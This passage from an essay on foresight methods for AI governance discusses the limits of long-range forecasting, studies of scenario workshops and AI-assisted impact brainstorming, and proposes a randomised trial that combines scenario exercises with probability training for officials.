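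Skill at forecasting over a few months may not extend to years. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said that hardly anyone in his earlier tournaments did appreciably better than chance when forecasting five years ahead, and that those who beat chance did no better than simple extrapolation. The longer record that McCaslin and colleagues cite is a little more encouraging, but a reduction in error during the first week of a three-month question is still little evidence of how accurate forecasts for 2045 will be.

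The effects may also wear off. Phadnis and colleagues gave their last questionnaire on the day of the workshop, and they list how long the effect lasts as a question for future research. They also note that companies like Shell use scenarios continually, which may affect people differently from a one-day workshop. Their participants were not accountable for their recommendations, whereas a minister may have defended her AI policy in public for years. She may be as hard to persuade as the transport experts who were completely certain at the start.

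It is also hard to decide what to measure in exercises about AI. The RAND workshop on AI governance had no formal evaluation. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) evaluated foresight workshops with 54 participants in ten sessions. Teams listed the possible effects of a chatbot companion and of a system for allocating donated kidneys. They used either free brainstorming or one of two structured methods, with or without help from AI.

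The AI assistance improved the assessments of the chatbot on measures such as how plausible and unusual the suggested effects were. It made little difference for the kidney system, which requires more specialised knowledge to assess. These results are relevant to the search for possibilities. But Govers and colleagues were testing the AI assistance, so the results don't show that foresight exercises improve judgement about society in 2045.

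The Futures Wheel, one of the structured methods, might even exclude slow risks. A team writes a trend in the centre of a page and surrounds it with rings of consequences, adding each one only if everyone finds it plausible. One sceptical official could therefore keep a gradual loss of influence off the page. For structural risks, it would be better to record the disputed consequence along with the objection.

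### Using scenarios and forecasts together

Scenarios can suggest questions that forecasters would not have thought to ask, and forecasts can show how seriously to take the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's conditional trees combined the two in this way. Tetlock, despite his doubts about five-year forecasts, also thought it worth looking for early signs that a scenario was unfolding.

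In the invented country, the story in which ministries lose their backup staff gives forecasters a question about staff numbers in 2031. If they put the chance of that loss at 5 percent, the ministry can look for other weaknesses first, but at 60 percent the rule on backup staff becomes urgent. The ministry can update the estimate every year without rewriting the story.

It is less clear whether people who practise both methods forecast better than people who practise one. The first year of the tournament compared scenario training with probability training but had no group that received both. A government could test the combination by randomly dividing officials into four groups, which would receive scenario exercises, probability training, both or neither. All would answer the same forecasting questions about appeals, automated claims and backup staff, for dates between 2028 and 2031. They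 would also list the risks of a proposed policy in which the organisers had hidden a serious flaw, then decide whether to adopt it. The organisers could compare the officials' confidence with their accuracy, and have independent judges count the risks each official listed.

Such a trial would need far more people than a normal workshop. The tournament had about 177 people in each group, and 30 officials in a workshop could easily be too few to detect an improvement as small as the one from scenario training. Several departments could pool their workshops to get enough people, but they would have to agree on the questions before anyone read a scenario.
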